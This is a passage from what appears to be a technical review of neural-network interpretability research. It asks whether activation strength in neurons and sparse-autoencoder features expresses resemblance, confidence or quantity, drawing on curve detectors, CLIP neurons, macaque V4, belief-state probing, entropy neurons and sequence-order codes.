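The tuning curves also show that a single activation reveals little about the input. If σ is 20 degrees, the response falls to half its peak about 24 degrees to either side of the preferred orientation. An activation at half the maximum could come from a curve turned clockwise, a curve turned anticlockwise, or a well-aligned shape that is too flat or has a corner in it. We may be able to judge from the activation how close the match is, but not how the input differs from the preferred curve.

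Barely perceptible changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawings sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that curve detectors are fragile, and they found the same problem in other families of neurons as early as the network's second layer. So activation follows visible resemblance well on average, but two images that look the same to a person can have quite different activations. A moderate activation on a single image is therefore weak evidence of how closely that image resembles the preferred input.

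In the follow-up paper *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then used the same ideas to build a version by hand. Their artificial neurons approximate the responses of the network's own neurons across a range of radii and orientations. This suggests that the intermediate responses come from how a detector adds up smaller lines and curves, with no separate mechanism for grading the match.

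### Curve features in sparse autoencoders

The curve neurons in 3b leave gaps between their preferred orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on this layer and four earlier ones. Some learned features closely match the known curve neurons, and others respond to orientations in the gaps. To avoid relying on top examples, Gorton sampled images from ten even intervals of each feature's activation range, and the features shown in the paper are interpretable in every interval. The paper is an early report based on chosen examples, so it doesn't establish how common such features are.

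The new features change what a weak activation of a curve neuron might mean. Suppose a curve's orientation falls between those that two neighboring neurons prefer, so it activates both weakly. It is a poor example of either neuron's preferred curve, but it may be an excellent example of a curve at its own orientation, for which the SAE has a feature and the layer has no neuron. How weak the match appears therefore depends partly on which units a researcher can compare the curve against.

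Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton strengthened the penalty on activations, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and the maximums of the single features rose, as expected if the double feature were a failure of the SAE. A partial activation of the original neuron might therefore be a weak match to either of two different curves.

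Curve neurons in two earlier layers respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from the ones they prefer. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses "echoes". For 3b:379, such a curve is about as far from the preferred input as a rotated curve can be, and the neuron's pre-activation is strongly negative. A neuron that measured resemblance by angle alone should not respond to this curve.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Structuring Sparsity*. Their method resembles an SAE but looks for groups of directions instead of single ones. In InceptionV1, it found a group that stays active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through a full circle, the group's state moves around a closed loop, which they broke down into simple waves. The largest wave accounts for 59% of the variance and repeats every 360 degrees. Another, with 18%, repeats every 180 degrees,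 so it has the same value for a curve and its upside-down version. A third, with 12%, repeats every 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues argue that the neurons with echoes read from the 180-degree wave.

A toy neuron that combines the two largest waves shows how this could work. Its pre-activation is p cos θ + q cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the preferred curve. This equals p + q for the preferred curve and q − p for the upside-down curve.

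| p | q | Preferred curve | Upside-down curve | Activation for the upside-down curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (an echo) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The same two waves produce an echo or a clean detector, depending on how the neuron weights them. If this is right, an echo is still a kind of resemblance, because an upside-down curve lies along the same axis as the original and differs only in the direction it bends.

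Fel and colleagues go further and describe the separate curve features as an artefact of the SAE, which uses several features to cover one continuous quantity.

### Curves and corners in vision transformers

Vision transformers, which have replaced networks like InceptionV1 in many uses, divide an image into a grid of square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers 6,600 hand-annotated SAE features from three such models. It identifies curve detectors in the second layer of one model and repeats the tuning experiment on them. Each feature consistently fires at a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle. Curve tuning therefore occurs in models other than InceptionV1, and in SAE features as well as individual neurons.

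An early-layer feature for L-shaped corners fires when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid but does not when the same corner is split across several patches, even though a person would call the two corners identical. If activation follows visual resemblance, that resemblance has to be measured within a patch.

Deeper in a transformer, the patch where a feature fires may not contain what made it fire, because attention moves information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced feature activations in a vision transformer back to the image patches that caused them, which were often not the patches where the features fired. One feature looked as if it responded to open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, so they describe it as a feature for a roaring face. Inserting the patches picked out by attribution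 into images controlled the feature better than inserting the patches with the highest activations. Attribution mostly confirmed what the images suggested about 3b:379, but for these features it often changes the interpretation. Someone who took the roaring-face feature for a mouth detector would be puzzled by its low activation on a clear open mouth.

### Neurons for people, moods and places

In the layer after 3b, Cammarata and colleagues found a neuron that looked like another curve detector, except that it also responded at two other angles. Dataset images showed that the neuron detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and the extra responses fit the outline of a tilted circle. From about this point in the network, it becomes more natural to describe preferred inputs as things in the world than as shapes.

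CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet, provides a much more extreme example. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in the last convolutional layer of its image side that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the written word "spider", even though these inputs have almost nothing in common visually.

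A neuron for Donald Trump responds strongly to photographs and caricatures of him and to his campaign slogans. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images without seeing the activations, and found that over 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron also fires more weakly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. To compare people fairly, Goh and colleagues used only photographs of each person giving a speech at a microphone with their face clearly visible. The neuron responded more strongly to people more closely associated with Trump, as judged informally. The photographs showed similar scenes, so visual likeness explains the differences poorly, although facial similarity might contribute.

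Pre-activations below zero are also interpretable. For the Trump neuron, the most negative came from images of certain musicians, video games, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. Goh and colleagues' first sample contained only four images related to black or gay rights, so they collected ten more on each subject without looking at the activations. These reliably gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Specific symbols, such as a rainbow flag or a photograph of Martin Luther King, gave −4 or below, and images with broader symbols were closer to −3. The negative side is therefore graded too, although the ReLU again removes the gradation. A mental illness neuron has a similar scale, from words like "depression" through sad faces down to pets and sporting events.

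Goh and colleagues suggest that such inputs could be seen as opposites "in a very abstract way". We can work out the opposite of a curve from geometry before running the experiment, but nobody could have predicted that a video game would be among the opposites of a politician.

The activations of a neuron for East Africa are harder to read as degrees of resemblance to one preferred input. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for it. The strongest activations fall on flags, country names and other explicit national symbols, while the medium ones, which are much more common, seem to be mostly about the ethnicity of the people pictured. Goh and colleagues suspect that ethnicity gives weak evidence about a region but is available in any image with people in it, while flags give strong evidence but are rare. In that case, the activation would be closer to a measure of confidence. The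 change could also mean that different levels of activation stand for different concepts. This neuron may be unusual, since it was the first they had studied closely that changed so distinctly between medium and strong activations.

### Preferred and anti-preferred images in the brain

Neuroscientists have also tended to describe visual neurons by their preferred input. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, tested this description by recording from macaque V4, a visual area that responds to shape, texture and colour. They measured the skewness, or lopsidedness, of each neuron's responses to natural images. A value near 0 indicates that some images raise the response well above its usual level and others push it well below. A value around 2, the skewness of an exponential distribution, indicates a single tail of strong responses. The median was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons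 and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet50, an image classifier.

The V4 neurons therefore seemed to have anti-preferred images as well as preferred ones. To check, Gondur and colleagues trained models to predict each neuron's responses, used them to find the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses among 500,000, and showed those images to the monkeys. The neurons fired less for the anti-preferred images than for a blank grey screen. Many of the anti-preferred images were as vivid and detailed as the preferred ones, so a low response did not simply mean that the image contained nothing relevant.

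The V4 models differ from the curve detectors, for which the preferred curve determines its opposite. In the V4 models, neurons with similar preferred images usually had different anti-preferred images, as if the two were paired at random. The preferred input therefore shows only what produces a neuron's strongest response. A middling response might come from an image that contains neither kind of feature, or from one that contains both, with their effects partly cancelling out.

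People seem to need examples from both ends of the response range to understand these neurons. Gondur and colleagues asked volunteers to guess which of two images would produce a larger response. For the V4 models, seeing both preferred and anti-preferred examples beforehand helped, while seeing only one kind was about as useful as seeing neither. For ResNet50 units, preferred examples alone worked as well as both together.

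The low end of an artificial unit's range is informative. When Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to predict ResNet50 units, adding anti-preferred images to the preferred ones substantially improved the predictions, even for activations after the ReLU. Their explanation is that a predictor trained only on a dog detector's preferred images may learn small differences between breeds but never learn that the unit does not respond to cats or aeroplanes.

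### Resemblance without visual likeness

A flattened arc resembles a full one in shape, but Mike Pence's link to Donald Trump may be that they belong to the same topic. Goh and colleagues think of CLIP's neurons as something like topics, which activate together for things that would be close in a word embedding, where words used in similar ways have nearby positions. This fits CLIP's training, because the model learned to match pictures with text, and people often write about Pence and Trump together. A weak activation on a photograph of Pence would then mean roughly that the picture is associated with Trump, not that the man in it looks a bit like Trump or might be him.

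Other neurons in CLIP respond to other kinds of resemblance. One that detects the ending "-ing" seems to respond roughly according to how many single-letter edits separate a string from its target. Another responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share little except their spelling. With enough kinds of resemblance to choose from, one can connect almost any weak activation to the preferred input after the fact. The claim that a weaker activation means a weaker resemblance is therefore informative only if someone measures resemblance independently of the neuron and uses it to predict the activations. The experiments with curves do this, but the comparison of politicians does so only informally, because it relies on people's intuitions about who is associated with whom.

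*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a MonoSemanticity score for SAE features, which measures how similar pairs of images are, weighting strongly activating images more heavily. A high score means that the images that activate the feature strongly are alike. It doesn't show that activation falls as images become less like the strongest examples, because a feature that fired only on pictures of dogs, but at random strengths, could also score well. Plotting each image's similarity to the strongest examples against its activation would test this more directly.

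Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, came closer to testing whether activation strength tracks resemblance. They divided images into a four-by-four grid and had one model caption each square. For each SAE feature, a language model read the captions and activations from five strongly activating images and described what they had in common. It then used this description to predict the feature's activation on every square of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. Across 27 combinations of SAE design, vision transformer and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In a control with shuffled captions, it was about −0.01.

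Even a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to only about 19% of the variation in activation. Some features did much better, such as one described as "water". In a small survey, people's predictions for that feature had an average correlation of 0.63 with its real activations, and the language model's had a correlation of 0.88. The low averages could mean that most features don't measure resemblance to anything a person would name. They could also come from the captions, which briefly described texture, shape and colour. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captioning discards visual information. Even 3b:379 might look mediocre by this method, because a caption that said "a dark curved line" would leave out the orientation.

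## Does activation strength express confidence?

A sharp curve that is slightly too flat is a poor match to a curve neuron's preferred input, and it is also weak evidence that the preferred kind of curve is present. A moderate activation could reflect either fact. The idea that activation expresses confidence is also ambiguous, because it can mean any of three things:

- An observer can work out from the activation how likely the concept is to be present.
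- The network itself uses the strength of the activation as a measure of how likely the concept is, so later layers respond cautiously to a weak one.
- The feature is about confidence, as another feature might be about bridges, and fires when the network is unsure of something.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

### What an observer can infer

Bayes' rule describes how an observation should change the odds of a hypothesis:

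posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For the Arabic-script feature, the likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given activation is on Arabic-script tokens than on other tokens. Bricken and colleagues published the share of Arabic-script tokens at several activation levels, so we can calculate the ratio from those shares.

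| Activation of the feature | Share in Arabic script | Odds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (any token) | 0.13% | 0.0013 | 1 |
| Barely active | 25% | 0.33 | 256 |
| Active at any level | 81% | 4.3 | about 3,300 |
| Above 5 | 98% | 49 | about 37,600 |

Even when the feature is barely active, it multiplies the odds of Arabic script by 256, which makes it as strong a piece of evidence as eight heads in a row would be that a coin has two heads rather than being fair.

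An activation of zero is much weaker evidence. If the feature fires on half of all Arabic-script tokens, a zero only halves the odds that the token is in Arabic script. If it fires on nine in ten, a zero divides those odds by ten. In either case, the evidence changes more from zero to a barely active feature than from there to an activation above 5.

The probability that goes with an activation also depends on how common the thing the feature detects is in the data. If the likelihood ratios stayed the same, a barely active feature would mean a 98% chance of Arabic script in a collection where a fifth of the tokens are in that script, but only about a 0.3% chance in a collection where one token in 100,000 is. The same problem would affect any feature used as an alarm for something rare, because most of the alarms can be false even when an activation is strong evidence.

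An observer with enough labelled data can infer a probability from this feature's activation, but this doesn't show that the activation measures probability. A doctor can use a thermometer reading to estimate how likely a patient is to have flu, although the thermometer measures temperature. Similarly, an observer could learn to infer probabilities from an activation that measured resemblance, or from one that mixed a real signal with interference.

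### When a match is also evidence

Resemblance and confidence can even be the same number. Suppose an input x is either pure noise or a fixed pattern s with noise added, and the noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the pattern is

−|x − s|² / 2σ² + |x|² / 2σ² = (s·x − |s|²/2) / σ²

The terms in |x|² cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Neurons and SAE encoders compute this kind of expression before applying their nonlinearity. Adding the log prior odds gives the posterior log-odds, and since the log prior odds are also constant, the bias can include them. A ReLU then outputs the posterior log-odds when the pattern is more likely than not, and zero otherwise.

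If the pattern has length 1 and σ is 0.5, the log-likelihood ratio is four times the amount by which the match s·x exceeds 0.5. With even prior odds, matches of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give odds of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. A plot of this unit's response would rise smoothly as the input came to resemble the pattern, much like the tuning curves of the curve neurons. Someone who knew the statistics of the input would recognise the same rise as growing confidence, but the plot alone isn't enough to decide which description is better.

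Resemblance and confidence can differ. An input of 2s is as far from the pattern as a blank input is, yet it gives odds of about 400. Confidence also depends on how common the pattern is. With prior odds of 0.0013, as for Arabic script, a perfect match in this example gives odds of only about 0.01, and a ReLU unit that computed the posterior log-odds would output zero. Halving the noise would raise the odds for the same match to about 4. None of these differences would change the output of a unit that measured only resemblance.

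This derivation shows that a network could compute log-odds with its ordinary operations, without a separate mechanism for confidence. Real concepts rarely consist of one pattern in Gaussian noise, so the derivation doesn't establish that any particular feature computes log-odds.

### How strength acts on the next token

The network's use of activation strength is easiest to see at the last layer, where a feature adds directly to the logits. For two candidate tokens A and B,

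ln [P(A) / P(B)] = r + f · (w_A − w_B)

Here f is the feature's activation, w_A and w_B are its weights on the two logits, and r is the contribution of everything else. Suppose tokens A and B would be equally likely without the feature, and the feature makes A three times as likely as B. At five times the activation, A is 3⁵ = 243 times as likely as B. At a fifth of the original activation, A is only about 1.25 times as likely. This may be one reason weak activations look less meaningful than strong ones.

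Independent pieces of evidence add in log-odds, so a last-layer feature works like evidence for particular tokens, weighted by its activation. This applies only to the feature's direct effect. An earlier feature acts mostly through later layers, which may amplify or cancel its contribution. Even at the last layer, a final rescaling step makes the effect only approximately proportional to the activation.

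The formula also holds whatever the feature represents. A feature for high temperatures would add more to the logit of "sweltering" as its activation rose, even if its activation measured degrees rather than confidence. Some caution may also be in the weights instead of the activation. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They suggest it makes sense for the model to be careful about raising the probability of "fr", which occurs in base64 but is also a common abbreviation for French.

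The activation of their DNA feature looks more like accumulating confidence. The feature may be inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active feature. A short string such as CAT is ambiguous, but a long string containing only the letters A, C, G and T is almost certainly DNA.

Suppose DNA strings use A, C, G and T equally, and other strings of capitals use all 26 letters equally. Each further A, C, G or T then multiplies the odds that the string is DNA by 6.5. If the prior odds are one in a million, they reach about 0.49 after seven letters, 3.2 after eight and 135 after ten. A ReLU unit that computed log-odds would output zero for the first seven letters, about 1.2 after the eighth, and about 1.9 more with each letter after that.

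The feature's inactivity early in the sequence fits this account, but it would also fit a feature that measured how much of the recent text was DNA. The two would differ later in the sequence, because the log-odds should keep rising with each letter, while the share of recent text that is DNA can't rise above 100%. Bricken and colleagues describe where the feature is on and off, but do not trace how its strength grows along a sequence.

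### Belief states in transformers

Researchers can test for confidence more directly when they know the correct probability at every token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between states that an observer can't see and emits a token at each move. The best possible predictor tracks a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

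In one simple process, the tokens repeat the cycle 0, 1, random bit. At first, all three positions in the cycle are equally likely. If the first token is a 1, there is a two-thirds chance that the random bit comes next and a one-third chance that the fixed 0 does. If the second token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so the next token will be 0. The intermediate values in such a belief state, such as two-thirds, are probabilities by definition.

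For the main test, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states, whose possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They used linear regression to look for these belief states in the transformer's activations, and found a plane in its 64-dimensional final state that closely reproduced the fractal. The result held on inputs they had not used for the regression. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point in the middle.

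In that process, the belief state contains the same information as the probabilities of the next token, so the transformer might have represented only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process with 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore represented more information than it needed to predict the next token, but the researchers had to combine the activations of every layer to recover all of it.

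These models were tiny and trained on nothing else, but in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar representations in six ordinary language models. They prompted each language model with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model. Across the six language models and 40 hidden Markov models, a linear probe (a regression from activations to a known quantity) recovered the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

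They then edited the activations at the last ten positions to correspond to a different belief. The models' predictions shifted toward those the new belief implied, especially when the edit was in the final third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not shift them toward those same predictions. This is good evidence that the models use what the probe found. But a belief state includes a prediction of the next token, and changing that part alone could have produced the shift. Balcells and colleagues also changed beliefs while holding the next-token prediction constant, but whether such changes affect later predictions is unresolved.

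The intervention matters because a probe can recover information that the model barely uses. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), probes recovered a running count and the token's position almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9998. The paper treats this as evidence only that the information is available, and transplants activations between runs to test whether the model uses it. In one task, transplanting the full state at a layer gave a restoration score of 0.76, transplanting only the subspace that the researchers had identified gave 0.34, and transplanting a random subspace gave 0.015. The identified subspace mattered, but it accounted for less than half of the full state's effect. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that priors, likelihoods and posteriors can all be decoded from the later layers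 of models fine-tuned to choose flights for users, but says that its probes can't show whether the belief affects the models' choices.

### Is a single feature calibrated?

Language models can therefore represent graded probabilities and probably use them, but this doesn't show that a single SAE feature's activation is one of those probabilities. Researchers found the subspaces containing the belief states above by regression on the right answers, whereas an SAE learns its features without those answers.

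In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped SAE features with related directions in the language model Gemma-2-9B. The combined activity of the features in 13 clusters seemed to fill a triangle or tetrahedron, as probability distributions over three or four possibilities would. The corners of one cluster seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person.

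Such a shape can also arise when each feature simply covers its own region, but then the best single feature should predict the next token as well as the position within the shape does. The position predicted better on at least one of two tests in five of the 13 clusters, and in none of three random clusters. Steering the model toward the corners gave less convincing evidence, since the random clusters scored about as well as most of the real ones. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. If he is right about the five clusters, confidence there depends on the balance among several features, and one partial activation gives only partial information about it.

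Even the balance may be too simple a description. According to *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on curved surfaces, so pushing the activations in a straight line can change aspects of the belief the researcher meant to leave alone. An activation along a fixed direction would track such a belief only over short stretches of the surface.

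Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, give a theoretical reason to expect single directions to work. They model text as generated by hidden concepts and show that, under certain conditions, a language model's state is approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of those concepts. One condition is that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. The theory is therefore less secure where the model should be uncertain, which is mainly where partial activations are interesting.

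They also tested how well features match log-probabilities in practice. For each of 27 concepts, they trained a linear classifier on pairs of texts that differed only in that concept, and used it to estimate the concept's log-probability. SAE features had correlations of about 0.60 to 0.70 with these estimates, and features from their own method about 0.70 to 0.80. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Each pair also contrasts two definite values of a concept, such as singular and plural, so a feature could do well by distinguishing those values without representing degrees of doubt between them.

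The scales also don't match, because a log-probability of zero means certainty, while an SAE activation of zero usually means that the concept is absent. Liu and colleagues therefore roughly convert log-probabilities back into probabilities before applying their sparsity penalty. If the theory is correct, an ordinary SAE penalises the wrong quantity, which could especially distort weak activations.

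A feature would be calibrated if each activation level corresponded to a fixed probability that the concept is present. One could test this by strengthening the evidence for one concept in known steps and recording a single feature's activation at each step. None of these studies includes this test, so the claim that models use the strength of individual SAE features as confidence is plausible but unproven.

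### Features about confidence

A feature can also be about uncertainty. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found one SAE feature that fires on familiar names such as LeBron James and another that fires on unfamiliar ones, including the invented player Wilson Brown and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

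Adding the unknown-entity direction to the chat version of the smaller model made it refuse almost every question about unfamiliar entities, and could make it decline to answer about a famous player. Adding the known-entity direction had the opposite effect and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. These features affect whether the model admits ignorance, but the added vectors were about twice as long as the layer's entire state, so the experiment reveals little about how the model responds to natural partial activations. The researchers also chose the features by how often they were on or off, and discarded the half-known entities, for which partial activations would be most informative.

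In a second experiment, Ferrando and colleagues did use activation levels. They looked for features whose average activation just before an answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model fires in ordinary text on undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. As a detector of wrong answers, it has an AUROC of 73.2%, so if we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, the wrong one will have the higher activation about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC depends only on how the activations rank, so squaring every activation would leave it unchanged. The result therefore shows that higher activation tends to accompany a greater risk of error, but not that a given level corresponds to a particular risk.

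Other units change the model's confidence without representing a concept. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several language models. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but they write in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Their output increases the length of the layer's state vector. The model then rescales the vector to a standard size, which shrinks everything else in it, including the parts that determine the logits.

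For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% for three tokens. If an entropy neuron halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The tokens stay in the same order, but the model's confidence in the top token falls.

Stolfo and colleagues tested one such neuron in GPT-2 Small on passages that repeated themselves, where the model can predict the second half very confidently. Holding the neuron at its normal level during the repetition reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but limited the loss when the model was confidently wrong. They also found neurons that regulate confidence by moving predictions toward or away from each token's overall frequency.

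Strong activation of an entropy neuron lowers the model's confidence, whereas a bridge feature that expresses confidence would activate more strongly when the model is more confident that the text is about a bridge. The existence of entropy neurons therefore doesn't support the idea that other features express confidence through their strength. It might even count slightly against it, because a model with separate machinery for uncertainty has less need to express it in every feature. But entropy neurons regulate overall confidence in the next-token prediction, and they can't carry information to later layers about whether a particular text is about a bridge.

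### How to separate confidence from resemblance

A measure of confidence should combine evidence from different sources, including evidence that doesn't change how the input looks. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that language models combine activation steering and examples in the prompt in roughly this way. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a particular personality, such as a psychopathic one, and also added a vector for that personality to its activations. In their mathematical model, the strength of the vector and the accumulated examples each add to the log-odds that the personality applies. Its predictions for held-out steering strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities.

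Because the effects of steering and examples on the log-odds add together, the probability can change suddenly. If the log-odds start at −4, the probability is about 2%. Adding 2 through either steering or examples alone raises the probability to about 12%, but adding 2 through each raises it to 50%.

This suggests that strength along a direction affects the model's output much as evidence does. However, the direction was a difference between two sets of average activations, not an SAE feature, and the researchers set its strength. With only two possible answers, any intervention that moves the logits steadily would also add to the log-odds. The result doesn't show whether the strength of the model's own features depends on the evidence.

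To find that out, an experimenter could hold the match between the input and the concept constant while changing the prior odds or the reliability of the input. The pattern-in-noise example gives the following pre-activations:

| Unit and condition | Match of 0.5 | Match of 0.75 | Match of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, even prior odds | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Log-odds, prior odds of 10 to 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
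| Log-odds, even prior odds, noise doubled | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Resemblance, all three conditions | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With a language model, it is hard to change the prior odds without also changing resemblance. Mentioning a launch pad makes a spacecraft more likely, but it also makes the passage more similar to other passages about spacecraft, so a feature should respond whether it tracks confidence or resemblance.

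Meaningless tags would avoid this. The prompt could contain many short passages, each preceded by one of two invented words. In one version, nine in ten passages tagged with the first word are about spacecraft, compared with one in ten tagged with the second. The other version swaps the words. Both versions contain the same passages, and the final test passage has the same tag in both, so only the learned meaning of the tag changes. A feature for resemblance should barely respond to the swap. If a confidence feature doesn't respond either, the model may have failed to learn the tags, which the experimenter can check by asking it to guess the subject from a tag alone.

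The size of the response would show whether the feature expresses confidence as log-odds or as probability. If the pre-activation is proportional to the log-odds, as in the pattern-in-noise example, the swap should change it by the same amount for every test passage. If it is proportional to the probability, as the belief states of Shai and colleagues are, the swap should change it most for ambiguous passages. The swap would move the probability from 10% to 90% for a passage that is neutral on its own, but only from about 94% to 99.9% for one that favours spacecraft by 150 to 1.

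## Can activation strength stand for a quantity?

Some properties vary in amount, such as how hot a day is or how many characters a line of text contains. The simplest way for a network to represent the amount is to use one direction for the property and make the activation along that direction proportional to the amount.

Chris Olah's "Intensity as Scaling" property, from Anthropic's July 2024 updates, is a version of this idea. An older definition claimed both that every feature is a single direction and that features behave linearly. Research on circular features prompted Olah to separate these claims and keep only the second. In his view, a feature may occupy several dimensions, but moving along a ray from zero changes only its intensity, so any change of meaning requires a change of angle. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, going from Monday to Tuesday changes the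 angle, while moving outward from Monday only makes the representation of Monday more intense.

A network could represent temperature in two ways. It could use the length along a single "hot" direction, so that half the length means a cooler day. Or it could give 5 degrees and 30 degrees separate directions, so that the direction gives the temperature and the length gives only the intensity.

Even with a single "hot" direction, an SAE activation is unlikely to be strictly proportional to the amount. With a bias of −0.5, lengths of 1, 2 and 4 along a feature's direction give activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, so doubling the length more than doubles the activation. Many quantities also have no natural zero (20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C). It is more realistic to claim that activation rises steadily with the amount.

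### What one temperature feature can do to the next word

Suppose many texts describe a day's weather and then complete the phrase "The temperature that day was" with "cold", "mild" or "hot". The probability of each word depends only on the day's temperature. Could a single last-layer feature whose activation rises with temperature give the right probabilities for every day?

There is an argument that activation strength often can't stand for a quantity such as temperature. As a last-layer feature's activation rises, it can shift the odds between two words in only one direction, but in real text those odds may fall and then recover as the temperature rises. The model then needs at least two features, and someone who studied only one would see a strange fragment of how the model handles temperature. An on/off property, such as whether an HTML paragraph has just closed, avoids this problem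 because its feature has only one active level and so only one set of odds to match.

This might seem to rule out "mild", which should be most likely in the middle of the range. But suppose the feature has activation a, and the logits for "cold", "mild" and "hot" are 0, a − 1 and 2a − 4:

| Activation a | "cold" | "mild" | "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
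| 3 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 4 | 1% | 27% | 72% |

The probability of "mild" peaks at a = 2, although increasing a always raises the odds of "mild" over "cold" and of "hot" over "mild". The constants −1 and −4, which come from the rest of the layer's state and the model's biases, are essential because with logits of 0, a and 2a, the probability of "mild" could never exceed a third.

The restriction is therefore narrower than it first looks. For "mild", one divided by the probability is

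1 / P(mild) = e^(1−a) + 1 + e^(a−3)

For any word, this expression is a sum of exponentials, so it can fall and then rise but can't rise and then fall. The word's probability can therefore peak in the middle of the range but can't dip there. For example, a single feature could not make "unpleasant" likely on freezing and scorching days but unlikely on mild days.

Two last-layer features could together make "unpleasant" likelier than "pleasant" in both cold and hot weather, which a single feature whose strength tracks temperature can't do. Suppose one feature measures degrees below 20°C and the other measures degrees above it. The log-odds of "unpleasant" over "pleasant" are −2 at 20°C, and each degree in either direction adds 0.2. The odds are then about 7 to 1 against "unpleasant" at 20°C, and about 7 to 1 in favour of it at 0°C and 40°C. Each feature still represents an amount by its strength,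 so the limit on what one last-layer feature can do with a quantity doesn't show that strength can't represent one.

### Strength as a code for order

Some of the clearest evidence that networks encode information in activation strength comes from how they store the order of a sequence. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single state, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols drawn from a set of 30. The networks had to read the whole sequence before repeating it, so the state had to contain all of it by the end of the input.

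The smallest networks seem to store each symbol at a strength that depends on its position. As a toy version, suppose each position has 0.4 times the strength of the one before. The sequence A, B, C becomes

1 × A + 0.4 × B + 0.16 × C

where each letter stands for that symbol's direction. A is the strongest, so the network outputs A, receives it back as its next input and subtracts it. B is now the strongest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The sequence C, B, A would use the same three directions with the strengths of A and C swapped.

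A reading of 0.4 for B means that B came second, not that there is less of B or more uncertainty about B. If A comes first and third, its reading is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16. After the network removes the 1, the remaining 0.16 represents the later A.

To test this account, Csordás and colleagues edited the state to replace one symbol with another, then checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence. The onion edit added the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled according to position. The other edits replaced a separate subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols.

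| Numbers in the state | Separate subspace per position | Separate subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |

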